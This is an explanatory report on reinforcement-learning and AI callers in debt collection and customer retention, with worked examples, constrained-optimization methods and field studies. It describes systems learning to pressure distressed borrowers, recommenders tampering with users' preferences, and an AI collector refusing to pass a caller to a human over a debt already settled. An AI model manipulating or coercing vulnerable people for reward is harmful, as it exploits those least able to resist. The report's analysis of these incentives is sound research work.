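# Learning systems in debt collection and customer retention: what limits they should respect when they act on people under stress

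## How learning systems are used to collect debts and keep customers

Lenders, debt collectors, tax agencies and subscription businesses contact the same people repeatedly, and software now makes many of the decisions about that contact. It chooses whom to text, when to call, how firm to sound and what discount to offer, and it adjusts those choices based on what has brought in money or kept customers before. Software of this kind is a *sequential optimizer*, a system that acts repeatedly on the same person and learns which actions increase its reward over time. The *reward* is the number the system is trained to increase, such as dollars collected or days a subscriber stays.

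Learning systems for debt collection are older than chatbots. According to *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022), Naoki Abe and colleagues described one in 2010 that they had built for New York State's tax department, with constraints on its actions, and that they expected to save $100 million over three years. The main change since then is that a program can now hold the phone conversation as well as schedule it.

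### One overdue account

Take a made-up borrower, Dana, who owes $400 on a store card and has just missed the due date. Her month might go like this:

| Day | State (what the system has on record) | Action | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $400 late; one late payment last year; payday falls on day 30 | Text with a payment link | $0 |
| 10 | Dana opened the text and did not pay | Automated phone call | $0, but she mentions that her employer cut her hours |
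| 17 | As before, plus a note about the hours | Offer to close the debt for $280 | $0, she turns it down |
| 21 | One refused settlement | Call asking her to promise $100 on payday | $0, she promises |
| 30 | A promise on file, due today | Reminder in the morning | $100 |

The text comes first because phone calls rarely reach the right person more than 8–10% of the time, according to FICO's *Using AI to Improve Debt Collection and Recovery Strategies* (FICO sells credit scores and collection software), and most customers prefer texts. The later rows follow what vendors advertise. Salient (2026), a company that sells AI agents to lenders, describes a system that logs a promise to pay, schedules the follow-up and contacts the borrower again if the money does not arrive. The system also sets timing, channel and tone from the borrower's history, and keeps notes of hardship so that someone who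 mentioned a lost job last month need not explain it again.

Four of the five rows in the table have a reward of zero. When the $100 arrives, it isn't obvious which contact led to the payment. It may have been the promise or the reminder, or Dana might have paid on payday anyway. Much of the technical work in this field is about answering that question.

### One message or a whole month

A *policy* is the rule that determines the system's next action from its records about a person. People can write a policy by hand ("text on day 3, call on day 10"), or a program can learn one from results.

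The simplest learner in common use is the *contextual bandit*. It uses a person's features to pick one of several actions, then updates its estimates based on the result. It repeats this for the next person or contact, without planning later steps. A system for collecting government debt in *Personalized next-best action recommendation with multi-party interaction learning for automated decision-making* (2021) comes close to this, although it learned from five years of past records. It predicted the reward of each of ten actions for each debtor, and in a pilot the agency used the actions that scored above 0.5.

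Full *reinforcement learning* goes after the total over the whole sequence of contacts. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the system tries to raise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later money count a little less. The worth of an action today is then today's expected reward plus γ times the worth of the situation that the action leads to, assuming the system acts well from there. *Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention* (2024) describes this as the key advantage of the method: it can improve the expected total from future interactions, where a one-step recommender improves only the next one.

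Some invented numbers for Dana's day 21 show the difference. Suppose a demand for the full $400 has a 10% chance of working immediately, and she stops answering if it fails. The demand has an expected value of $40. Asking for a promise brings in nothing that day, but it has a 60% chance of bringing in $100 on payday and, if she keeps the promise, a 50% chance of another $100 the month after. Its expected value is $60 plus $30, or $90 if we ignore the discount on later payments. A bandit that scores each contact by the money it brings in that day would therefore make the demand, while a planner, which also counts later payments, would ask for the promise.

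The gap is smaller in practice than this suggests, because a designer can give the bandit a slower reward, such as money collected within 60 days, and it would then get Dana's case right too. But it still can't choose today's action to prepare for tomorrow's. A planner could learn, without anyone programming it to, to open with a settlement offer that almost everyone refuses, because the refusal makes the next request look small. Planning ahead favors being patient with people or making them easier to persuade, depending on which earns more reward.

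### One attempt to cancel

The same terms apply to customer retention. Imagine a subscriber, also fictional, who pays $15 a month for a streaming service, has not opened it for five weeks and taps "cancel". These facts make up the first state. The system's first action is to show a screen asking why, and there is no reward yet. The subscriber picks "too expensive", which becomes part of the state, and the system offers three months at half price. Accepting would produce a reward of $7.50 a month, but the subscriber declines. The system adds the refusal to the state and opens a chat window where an assistant suggests pausing the account. The subscriber's bus arrives before they finish cancelling, so the system receives a reward of $15 on the next billing date.

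Published research on retention is usually about gentler actions than that. *BCRLSP* (2022) treats cash bonuses in a mobile app as a sequential decision problem. The system decides how large a bonus each customer gets at each point in their time with the app, so as to keep as many customers as possible within a fixed budget for each period. In tests on past data, it kept more customers than the methods it was compared with. Other designs don't try to influence whether customers leave. The model of podcast listeners in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) gives each user a fixed chance of leaving in every period, whatever the app does, so a system built on it gains nothing by making it harder to leave. A system rewarded for retention, by contrast, can gain by adjusting every screen a customer must go through to cancel.

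Some households also face both debt collection and companies' efforts to keep them as customers. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, included two subscription cases in a summary of its debt collection work. It had accused the companies of using *dark patterns*, designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, to lock customers into subscriptions they did not want. The FTC noted that such subscriptions can add to people's debts.

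### The people on the other end

In the second quarter of 2026, 4.9% of US consumers with a credit report had a debt with a third-party collector on it, according to the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026). The bank's notes imply that about 267 million people had credit reports in 2017, which would put the number at roughly 13 million. The figure excludes people whose original lender is still trying to collect. Derby (2026), in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*, reported that 5% of household borrowing was in some form of trouble by the third quarter, up 0.3 percentage points. That is about the same as before the pandemic and far below the level during the financial crisis, so these are figures for a fairly ordinary year.

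Many more people are in financial distress than in collections. In the survey for the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025*, 16% of adults had not paid all their bills in the previous month, and 8% said their family sometimes or often did not have enough to eat. Among renters, 23% had fallen behind on rent at some point in the past year. Four in ten adults with incomes under $50,000 said they could not cover a $100 emergency, the same amount Dana promised on day 21, from savings alone.

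The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that 49% of UK adults were vulnerable in May 2024 and that 24% had low financial resilience (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). The total is this high because the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) uses four broad drivers of vulnerability, including poor health and negative life events. For debt collectors and retention teams, a narrower definition matters more, in which a *vulnerable person* is someone whose distress, lack of money, addiction or lack of knowledge makes them easier to influence against their own interest. There is no official count of exactly this group. They are presumably a larger share of a collector's call list than of the public, since most people get onto the list because they are short of money.

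### AI callers in 2026

The cofounder of Altur, a startup that runs AI call centers, told Wired that the company places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month (Wired, May 2026, as reported by Futurism). Salient said that by December 2025 it was handling millions of calls a day and working with more than five of the ten largest US auto lenders (Fortune, 2025).

The most detailed public account is of Zoey, an AI collector built by the South African company Nutun. Cline (2026), in *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*, reported that Zoey made more than 1.8 million calls in one month and collected almost R7 million, working on more than 80,000 accounts. It checks the customer's identity, negotiates a payment arrangement and concludes it without a human agent, but passes complex cases to one. Nutun's analytics chief expected about 90,000 call attempts and 230 hours of talk on the day of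 the launch event. That averages about nine seconds per attempt, so the great majority can't have been conversations. By September, Nutun was preparing to deploy Zoey globally in November, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector*.

According to Cline, Zoey estimates each customer's chance of paying and how much they could pay, and it changes its tone during the call to match. Nutun's staff also do some of the learning. Its South African chief executive, Robert Amoils, told the launch audience that the company had changed Zoey's "harshness" about five months earlier. Nutun judged the change by its financial results. In parts of the portfolio, it brought a bigger pipeline of arrangements and a better net result, although a slightly smaller share converted. In other parts it worked less well, so Nutun now varies the setting by campaign. Amoils did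 not say whether the harsher or softer setting had worked better.

Futurism describes one of the calls in Wired's report, made to a Seattle man named Ben by Eve, an obviously artificial voice working for the debt collector ProCollect. Eve was calling about $266 claimed by a former landlord, which Ben had already settled. It asked whether he would like to pay by card or bank transfer and refused to connect him to a human. Ben began testing its limits and eventually drew it into a role-play in which he was "just a little guy" and the debt was a giantess. After a few minutes of this, the call went to a person, who confirmed that he owed nothing. Ben knew he had settled the debt, but someone less sure of their records, or more frightened, might have read out a card number.

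### The case for automation

Human debt collectors leave a lot of room for improvement. Americans filed more than 207,000 complaints about debt collection in 2024, according to CU Times (2025), citing the annual report of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The most common complaint was that the collector wanted money the person did not owe. A program doesn't lose its temper at the end of a shift, and a supervisor can review every call it makes. Salient's founder told Fortune that its agents are 30 times more compliant than human ones. That number is hard to use without a definition of compliance, but it is believable that the agents are more compliant. Automation does less to fix the most common complaint, because a polite program can still work from a bad record, as it did in Ben's call.

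Some borrowers may also prefer to deal with an AI. Davison's *It may be easier to talk to AI about overdue credit accounts* (2026) calls the conversation about a missed payment one of the most dreaded a consumer can have, embarrassing even when the cause was an oversight, and argues that a machine can make it easier. A system that has learned when people get paid and what they can afford can request $100 on payday instead of following a script that demands $400 on a Tuesday. AI had begun to help borrowers choose among hardship programs by December 2026, according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026).

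The promise of fewer contacts is less well supported. If all of Zoey's 1.8 million calls went to the 80,000 or so accounts that Nutun mentioned, each account got about 22 attempts in a month on average. A manager who pays human callers has to ration their time. Nutun's monthly figures work out to nearly R4 collected per automated attempt. When an attempt costs almost nothing, there is a financial incentive to keep calling unless the designers penalize the system for each call or the law caps the number of calls.

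### The same hundred dollars

In one version of Dana's story, she had worked overtime and the $100 in the last row of her table was spare, while in the other it was part of the rent. The reward is 100 in both. The system may well have a note about her reduced hours and can use it to choose its next action, but the reward doesn't go down when the landlord isn't paid. Nearly half of the consumers who had covered a cash shortfall told PYMNTS that doing so made their next paycheck or bills harder to manage, so the second version is plausible.

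Planning further ahead partly protects borrowers, because a borrower who falls behind on rent is less likely to repay the lender next month. This is a good reason to prefer a long planning horizon when the lender hopes to keep the customer. But the system counts only harm that affects the lender. Late fees, a skipped prescription or an eviction notice can hurt the borrower without reducing what the lender collects. Creditors also sell old debts, and a buyer who wants a single settlement has no financial reason to protect the borrower's ability to pay later.

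The streaming service likewise can't tell whether its $15 came from a subscriber who changed their mind about canceling or from one who ran out of time at a bus stop.

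## Why a reward for payment or engagement singles out vulnerable people

A reward that ignores where Dana's $100 came from would, by itself, only make the system indifferent to her circumstances. But if people in distress respond to pressure more strongly than other people do, a system that can recognize them gets more reward by pressing them. This is *targeting*, which means pressing vulnerable people more than otherwise similar people who are not vulnerable. It can arise without anyone programming it, as a small calculation shows.

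### A portfolio with two kinds of borrower

In this invented example, a lender has many overdue accounts. For each one, it can send a reminder or apply pressure through repeated calls, a deadline and talk of consequences. Most borrowers are steady, and they pay slightly less under pressure because some of them get annoyed and stop answering. A few are distressed, and under pressure they hand over money they need for food, rent or medicine.

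| Borrower | Share of accounts | A reminder brings | Pressure brings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 98% | $20 | $18 |
| Distressed | 2% | $5 | $30 |

A policy that can't distinguish the groups has to treat everyone alike. Reminders earn an average of 0.98 × $20 + 0.02 × $5 = $19.70 per account and pressure earns $18.24, so the policy sends reminders. Distressed borrowers avoid pressure only because there are too few of them to make it more profitable on average.

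Now suppose the policy can identify the distressed borrowers. It keeps sending reminders to the steady borrowers, presses the distressed ones and earns 0.98 × $20 + 0.02 × $30 = $20.20 per account. The gain of $0.50 comes entirely from the distressed 2%. Language models learned to single out the same share of users in one set of simulations. On 100,000 accounts the gain is $50,000, or $25 from each of 2,000 people. The lender's revenue rises by 2.5%, and the other 98,000 customers notice no change.

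Pressing a borrower can be profitable even when the borrower is probably not in distress. If pressing gains $25 from a distressed borrower and loses $2 on a steady one, it is profitable on average whenever the probability of distress is above 2/27, or about 7.4%. A clue such as a run of small, odd payments might appear in the records of 80% of distressed borrowers and 10% of steady ones. Only 14% of the people with the clue would be distressed, but that is well above the threshold. The system would therefore press all of them and earn an extra $0.20 per account, even though most of them would not be in distress.

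This result depends on pressure bringing in $30 from distressed borrowers. If it brought in only $4, because they had nothing left to give, the policy that earns the most reward would leave them alone. So the theory predicts that a payment reward singles out people who still have some money, need it for something else, and give way when pressed. They are not necessarily the poorest people, and finding out how common they are requires field data.

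The same logic applies to selling and retention. Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Harm* that personalization benefits consumers in many ways but can harm those who lack information or have behavioral biases. They also note that forbidding personalization has drawbacks.

### What it is worth to find out

Suppose the system can send a message before choosing between a reminder and pressure. This message brings in no money but reveals who is distressed; it might ask how things have been lately. Knowing who is distressed raises earnings from $19.70 to $20.20 per account, so the message is worth up to $0.50 per account. If it costs $0.10 to send, a system that plans ahead has a reason to send it to everyone. A bandit rewarded only for immediate money would stop sending it.

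A considerate collector would ask the same question in order to offer a payment plan, so no one can tell from the wording which kind of collector is asking.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) describe this formally in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a decision problem as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and ask what an optimal policy would do. A variable has *value of information* if the system could earn more by observing it before deciding. It has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy reacts to changes in it. In the extended example, distress has both.

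They also prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to a trait exactly when there is a response incentive on that trait. A policy is counterfactually unfair if changing the trait, for the same person, would change the decision. This kind of unfairness is close to the definition of targeting. For example, a lender presses a distressed borrower who would have received a reminder had she not been distressed.

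Deleting the "hardship" field from the records may not help. In one of the paper's examples, a university predicts applicants' grades. The predictor never sees an applicant's race, but it sees the high school, which race influences, so it still has an incentive to respond to race. The paper's remedy is to remove the high school too. For a collector's system, that would mean removing call transcripts, payment patterns and perhaps the time of day people answer. The system would then be back at $19.70, and also unable to offer Dana a plan that fits her reduced hours.

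Regulators or auditors can use the diagrams to establish that an incentive may exist, but not how strong it is. Whoever draws one must already know what causes what.

### Three kinds of limit

If the information has to stay, the alternative is to limit what the system does with it. The standard formal tool is the *constrained Markov decision process*, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the system maximizes reward while keeping stated costs under stated limits. Let r be the reward at each step and c the cost, and let π be the policy. In the most popular of the versions that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the problem is to

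maximize R(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

subject to C(π) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

where E means the expected value and d is the limit. The expectation covers the random course of each case and also the starting state. For a collector, the starting state is whichever borrower comes up next, so C(π) is an average over the whole portfolio.

In the example, let the cost be 1 when the system presses a distressed person and 0 otherwise, and suppose the lender sets d, the limit on average cost, at 0.05. Only 2% of borrowers are distressed, so pressing all of them produces an average cost of 0.02, and the limit has no effect. The average stays this low because it includes the 98% of borrowers whom nobody would press anyway, each of whom adds a cost of 0.

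Designers usually solve such problems by turning the limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* combines the two formulas into one number to maximize:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Here λ, which is never negative, is a penalty per unit of cost. Pressing a distressed person brings in $25 more than reminding them. With λ at $20, the system still presses every distressed person and gains $5 each time after the penalty. It stops only when λ is above $25. If some distressed borrowers would give up $60 under pressure, a penalty of $26 stops the system from pressing the others but not these borrowers, who presumably lose the most.

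The designer doesn't know these amounts in advance. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out that the weight a designer puts on a requirement has no straightforward relation to how well the final policy meets it. Tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the original problem. But they also prove that, under mild conditions, the highest reward a system can get within the limits equals the best achievable L when the penalties are chosen to make that best value as low as possible. In that sense, replacing limits with penalties loses nothing, provided the designer finds the right penalties.

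If the limit d in the example is tightened to 0.01, the system may press at most half of the distressed borrowers, and the most it can earn is $19.95. The right price is then exactly $25, and the best value of L at that price is also $19.95. But at $25, pressing none, half or all of the distressed borrowers gives the same L, so maximizing L does not ensure that the system respects the limit.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show that this problem is general. Their example is an agent that must spend a third of its time in each of two regions, and no fixed combination of rewards ensures that it learns to do so. Their solution is to keep adjusting the penalty while the system runs, raising it whenever the system has missed a requirement and lowering it whenever the system has exceeded one. They prove that the long-run average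 then stays within the limits. For a collector, this would mean a penalty that hovers around $25, with weeks in which the system presses every distressed borrower and weeks in which it presses none. The average would stay within the limit, but a distressed borrower's treatment would depend on the week in which they fell behind.

A *hard limit* forbids an action in a given situation, however much reward the action would bring. Wachi and colleagues' survey includes versions of the constrained problem in which the limit must hold with probability 1, in every case or even at every step, instead of on average. If the same limit of 0.05 applies to each account separately, it forbids pressing any distressed person, because pressing one counts as 1.

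One intermediate option is to limit the probability that something bad ever happens in a case. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a suitable limit on total cost guarantees a limit on that probability, but that the two are not equivalent. If the system presses one person ten times, that counts ten times toward the total cost but only once toward the probability. Neither limit helps if the 5% applies to the whole portfolio. A 5% limit among distressed borrowers would at least protect most of them.

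One way to build a hard limit is an infinite penalty. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier design in which the system tracks its remaining allowance and its reward drops to minus infinity once the allowance runs out. The paper itself uses a bounded penalty, which suits its proofs. It is simpler to remove the forbidden action from the system's options, much as Abe, Melville and colleagues did in *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2011), where legal rules defined which policies New York's tax system could consider.

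| Limit in the example | Distressed borrowers pressed | Collected per account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All | $20.20 |
| Average cost at most 0.05 | All | $20.20 |
| Average cost at most 0.01 | Half | $19.95 |
| Penalty of $20 per person | All | $20.20 |
| Penalty of $30 per person | None | $19.70 |
| Hard limit on pressing anyone who shows distress | None, if the lender recognizes them all | $19.70 |

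The condition in the last row matters a lot. Suppose the lender's test catches 80% of distressed borrowers, and the learning system can spot the rest from clues the test doesn't use. The system will press those borrowers, who make up 0.4% of the portfolio, and collect an extra $0.10 per account. A subtler problem is that once signs of distress rule out the most profitable action, calls earn more when distress never comes up. A planning system could learn to skip the open question and keep calls short.

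With these numbers, the lender could avoid the problem by banning pressure on all borrowers. The ban would also leave it with $19.70, because reminders were already the better choice for steady borrowers, and the lender would not have to test for distress. In a real portfolio, the ban would probably cost more, since some people who can easily pay ignore reminders.

### Changing the person

The system could also cause distress, not just respond to distress that was already there. Suppose a frightening first letter distresses 10% of the steady borrowers enough that pressure brings in $30 from each of them instead of $18. Each would have paid $20 after a reminder, so the system now collects $10 more from each. This adds $0.98 per account if the system can tell whom the letter frightened, nearly twice the value of finding the people who were already distressed.

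Everitt and colleagues say a system can have an *instrumental control incentive* when its decision affects a variable that in turn affects its reward. Their example is a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks and can affect its users' opinions. Emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, so the system has something to gain by showing users posts that stir up strong emotions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learning system would act on such an incentive. They call this behavior *user tampering*. They consider it learnable if the system could raise its reward by changing the user's preferences. The system exploits it if, in some situation, it acts differently from how it would have learned to act if its recommendations had no effect on preferences.

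Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earned a reward for each click. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources. The researchers built in one psychological effect, loosely based on studies of social media: seeing articles from the opposing side made users more inclined to click on articles from their own.

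The system learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it had no way of polarizing, it recommended what they already liked. It used the same phases with users who had not been part of the training.

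The researchers built this small, artificial world with an opening for the system to find. It is good evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm will give up reward now to change a person and collect more later, but much weaker evidence of how often real people can be changed this way. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes a second simulation, in which the operator deliberately rewards the system for shifting users' beliefs. The paper says clearly that the simulation was not meant to prove that this happens in practice.

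Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their system with a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session, then sticks with whichever source has done best. The rule earned a similar reward. This deserves more attention than the polarization because it means a company might give up tampering without losing much reward, but couldn't detect tampering by looking for unusually high reward.

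Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that the recommender gains nothing by changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model becomes outdated when people change for reasons of their own, and that nobody knows how to separate those changes from the ones the recommender caused. In debt collection, this method would remove the reason to frighten steady borrowers, but a model based on borrowers as they were before any contact would still predict $30 from pressing a distressed one.

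A usable limit has to name particular kinds of influence, because a ban on all influence would rule out even a polite reminder, which changes what a borrower believes about the due date. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines a ban of this kind, under which a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions must develop just as they would have if the system had done nothing. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets this constraint is to do nothing.

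### What counts as manipulation

Here, *manipulation* means influence that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of giving them reasons. Other definitions differ, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it has intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Covertness and intent make a large difference for collectors.

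Many definitions of manipulation require the influence to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people toward an objective that is hidden from them. But when a debt collection system calls Dana and tells her to pay by tonight, she knows its objective. Carroll and Chan's paper classifies influence that a person is aware of and doesn't assent to as coercion, not manipulation. Dana doesn't know, however, that the system chose a hard tone because she had mentioned her hours. Whether that makes the call covert depends on how much a person has to know about the influence, which the paper leaves open.

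So a rule against covert influence could miss some of the worst calls. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) makes a similar point in general terms, calling covertness a good proxy for manipulation but one that sometimes backfires. A rule against false statements would miss other calls, because a collector can truthfully tell a borrower that some unpaid debts end up in court even when this lender would never sue that borrower.

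Intent is harder to define. Carroll, Chan and their coauthors count a system as intending a behavior if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. This definition is meant to distinguish systematic patterns from accidents, and it makes no claim about what goes on in a machine's mind. They stress that designers remain responsible for the system.

The bandit in the example only looks up two estimates for a distressed borrower, $5 and $30, and picks the larger. That is roughly enough for intent in this sense under a test the paper describes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, because the system performed the action, had an alternative, and estimated the action to be at least as good as any other. A second test, from Ashton, asks which results the system intends. It requires that the system can observe the result, foresee that its action will cause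 it, and benefit from it. The bandit meets this test for the payment but not for the missed rent, which it cannot observe. On this reading, it intends to collect $30 by pressing the borrower but does not intend the harm.

Leaving intent out of the definition also has a drawback. A bandit learns by trying things, so in its first weeks it will pressure some distressed borrowers at random. Carroll, Chan and their coauthors would hesitate to call that manipulation, even if it is covert and harmful, because the system is not doing it consistently. Six months later the same bandit may be pressuring only distressed borrowers, though the borrower loses $25 in both cases.

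It seems best to leave intent out when setting limits. A hard limit on pressing distressed people should hold during the random phase too, and checking whether the system kept to it doesn't require a theory of machine intent. Comparing the early weeks with the later ones is still useful, because a gap in treatment that widens as the system learns suggests that the reward is causing it.

### Do long-term rewards correct the problem?

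A lender could answer that the example omits later losses, because mistreated customers leave, default or complain. Carroll and Foote's paper supports this with the example of clickbait, which gets clicks now but erodes users' trust, so a system with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. Reducing clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

In the example, pressing a distressed borrower brings in an extra $25 now. If 30% of the people pressed take their business elsewhere, pressing is still profitable unless each customer lost would have brought in more than about $83 in future profit. If the loss also arrives a year later, and the system discounts later money by 10% a month, that figure rises to about $295. A customer to whom a bank hopes to sell a mortgage may well be worth that much. But people in distress are likely to be worth less to a lender in the future than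 other customers are, so counting lost future profit gives the least protection to the people who most need it.

There is no such correction for one-off debts, including old ones that a creditor has sold, and borrowers can't switch to a collector who treats them better. People also can't leave a tax agency. A subscription service can make cancelling so hard that customers who want to leave can't, which keeps its retention figures high.

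The correction also depends on people finding out what happened to them. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that uses AI to learn which products look better than they are, a property called glossiness. Users slowly discover the true quality. In the model, AI benefits users if the gloss wears off quickly and harms them if it lasts. Brookings' summary of the research for general readers, *A model of behavioral manipulation*, equates short-lived gloss with users discovering and correcting their mistakes. A subscriber can find out from the next bill, but someone who paid a debt collector out of fear of a lawsuit may never learn that no lawsuit was coming.

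A longer planning horizon can even make things worse. In another example from Carroll and Foote's paper, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first dose of conspiracy content, so the system loses 100 points, but each later dose earns 100 because his tastes have changed. A system that looks only one or two steps ahead has no reason to start, but one that looks at least three steps ahead does. The paper proves that, in a broad class of such problems, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to change a person if the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one.

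Training a system to maximize only its immediate reward isn't a reliable defense either. Such a system can still be rewarded for using clickbait, or for pressing a distressed borrower who will pay today. People also keep retraining and adjusting these systems, as Nutun did with Zoey's harshness. Carroll and Chan warn that this process can itself push a system toward whatever long-term strategy makes the company the most money.

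Addiction is the hardest case for the long-term argument. Someone who keeps betting because they can't stop produces the same retention figures as a satisfied customer. Measuring the reward over a longer period only adds more months of the addicted person's losses to it.

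## Field evidence from debt-collection systems

In the invented portfolio, targeting was profitable because distressed borrowers paid $30 under pressure instead of $5. Only field data can show whether real borrowers respond like this. Collectors have used learning systems on real debtors since at least 2009, and a few have published their results. These mostly cover how much money they collected, but some also show which debtors the systems pressured.

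### New York's overdue taxes

New York State's tax department collects more than $1 billion a year in overdue taxes. In December 2009 it began using a system, built with IBM, that recommends the next step for each debtor. The options include a letter, a phone call, a visit, a warrant (a legal claim on the debtor's assets) and a levy (an order for a bank or other third party to hand over the debtor's money).

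The system learned from past cases instead of by trial and error. It trained on about a million records, each a snapshot of one taxpayer's file (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, 2012). Each snapshot held about 200 facts, such as last year's tax payments and the number of financial sources open to a levy. The data also covered what staff did next and how much the taxpayer paid.

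The system first used these records to estimate how much money each action brought in right away from different groups of taxpayers. It then found the most profitable way to divide the available actions among the groups. Next it repeated the estimates, adding the money a case would probably bring in later under that plan. After several rounds, the estimated value of a warrant, which collects nothing by itself, included the money expected from the levy it makes legal.

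The system treated staff capacity as a limit on hours. In an example from Abe and colleagues, the call center had 225 staff hours a day and a phone call took 0.14 hours, or about eight minutes, so the center could make about 1,600 calls a day if it did nothing else. About 300 rules represented the law and the department's own policies. These were hard limits, as defined in the previous section, and each removed an action from the options for certain taxpayers. For instance, the system could not recommend a levy against someone without a warrant, or a letter to someone with an active promise to pay.

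The reward was the number of dollars collected. Creating a warrant took 0.01 hours (36 seconds) of staff time. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a warrant could also harm the taxpayer's credit, but the system counted only the staff time. A rule could have protected people in hardship even though the reward didn't include hardship. None of the four example rules that the department and IBM published does this, although some of the others may.

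The system learned to recommend different actions for the groups of taxpayers it formed. One group had paid little tax the year before, had an inactive sales tax account and had at least one financial source open to a levy. The system recommended warrants for 5,103 of the 5,255 cases in this group. In another group, whose members had paid more the year before, it recommended letters for 1,004 of 1,222 cases. This difference is sensible if a low tax payment is a sign of evasion, but it can also be a sign of a bad year, and an inactive sales tax account may belong to a shop that has closed.

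Collections rose by $83 million, or 8.22%, from 2009 to 2010. They had usually grown by 2–4% a year, so Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40–50 million of the increase. This before-and-after comparison can't show what the department would have collected in 2010 under its old rules. The economy was starting to recover, for one thing, and people with more income can pay more of their back taxes.

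Miller and colleagues argue that 2010 should have been a weak year for collections. Collections in 2009 were unusually high because banks had begun matching their account holders against a list of tax debtors, which exposed many new accounts to levies. The department was also short of staff for much of 2010, and it had forecast growth of only 3%. These are good reasons to think the system helped, but they don't show how much. Abe and colleagues say the software could run two models side by side until one was clearly better. If the department had kept its old rules for a random share of taxpayers, it would have had a proper comparison.

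The system also used less force, with 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies, while revenue per warrant rose by 22%. Dropping the 9% of warrants that brought in the least would have raised the average by about 10% at most, so the remaining warrants must have brought in more. Miller and colleagues describe this as a win for everyone. That is fair for the thousands of people who avoided a warrant or levy, but it is harder to say for those who still got one, since the system chose them for being likely to pay.

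### Human and AI callers at a Chinese lender

The most detailed evidence on automated callers comes from a Chinese online lender. Most of its customers are under 30, and most of its loans carry 24% annual interest. The lender introduced AI callers in 2018 and also had more than 2,000 human callers. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 22 million overdue debts that entered collection there from April 2021 through November 2022.

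The AI caller had a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognize as a machine's. It stated the debt, usually asked for payment within two hours, and sorted the borrower's reply into one of seven categories. Borrowers who asked for more time got only until the end of the day. If they said they had no money, the caller might suggest borrowing from family or friends. If they yelled or complained about the calls, their reply fit none of the categories, and the caller moved to its closing lines.

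The system followed a script and was not a sequential optimizer, though the lender upgraded the software from time to time. The study is useful because it shows how much repayment depends on who is asking, and because the lender's rules made two good comparisons possible.

One comparison uses small loans. For borrowers who had been late before, the lender permanently assigned nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal remaining to AI callers. Larger debts went to human callers by the sixth day past due. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the cut-off is probably due to the callers. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design.

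The other comparison is a randomized experiment with larger loans. Each month, the lender randomly selected 10% of the borrowers who were late for the second time. AI callers contacted half of them from day 2, when calls began, through day 5, and human callers took over after that. The other half had human callers throughout.

Choi and colleagues measured the share of the overdue amount collected by a given day, with the money collected discounted at 24% a year. A 9-point gap means that AI callers had collected 9 yuan less out of every 100 overdue.

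| Days past due | Small loans: AI callers' shortfall | Larger loans: shortfall after starting with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 points | 9 points |
| 30 | 9 points | 0.8 points |
| 360 | about 5 points | 0.7 points |

On the small loans, AI callers partly caught up after the first month. They kept calling almost twice a day for the whole year, while the human callers cut back. The early shortfall was probably larger than measured, because AI callers still handled most of the debts just above the cut-off until day 6.

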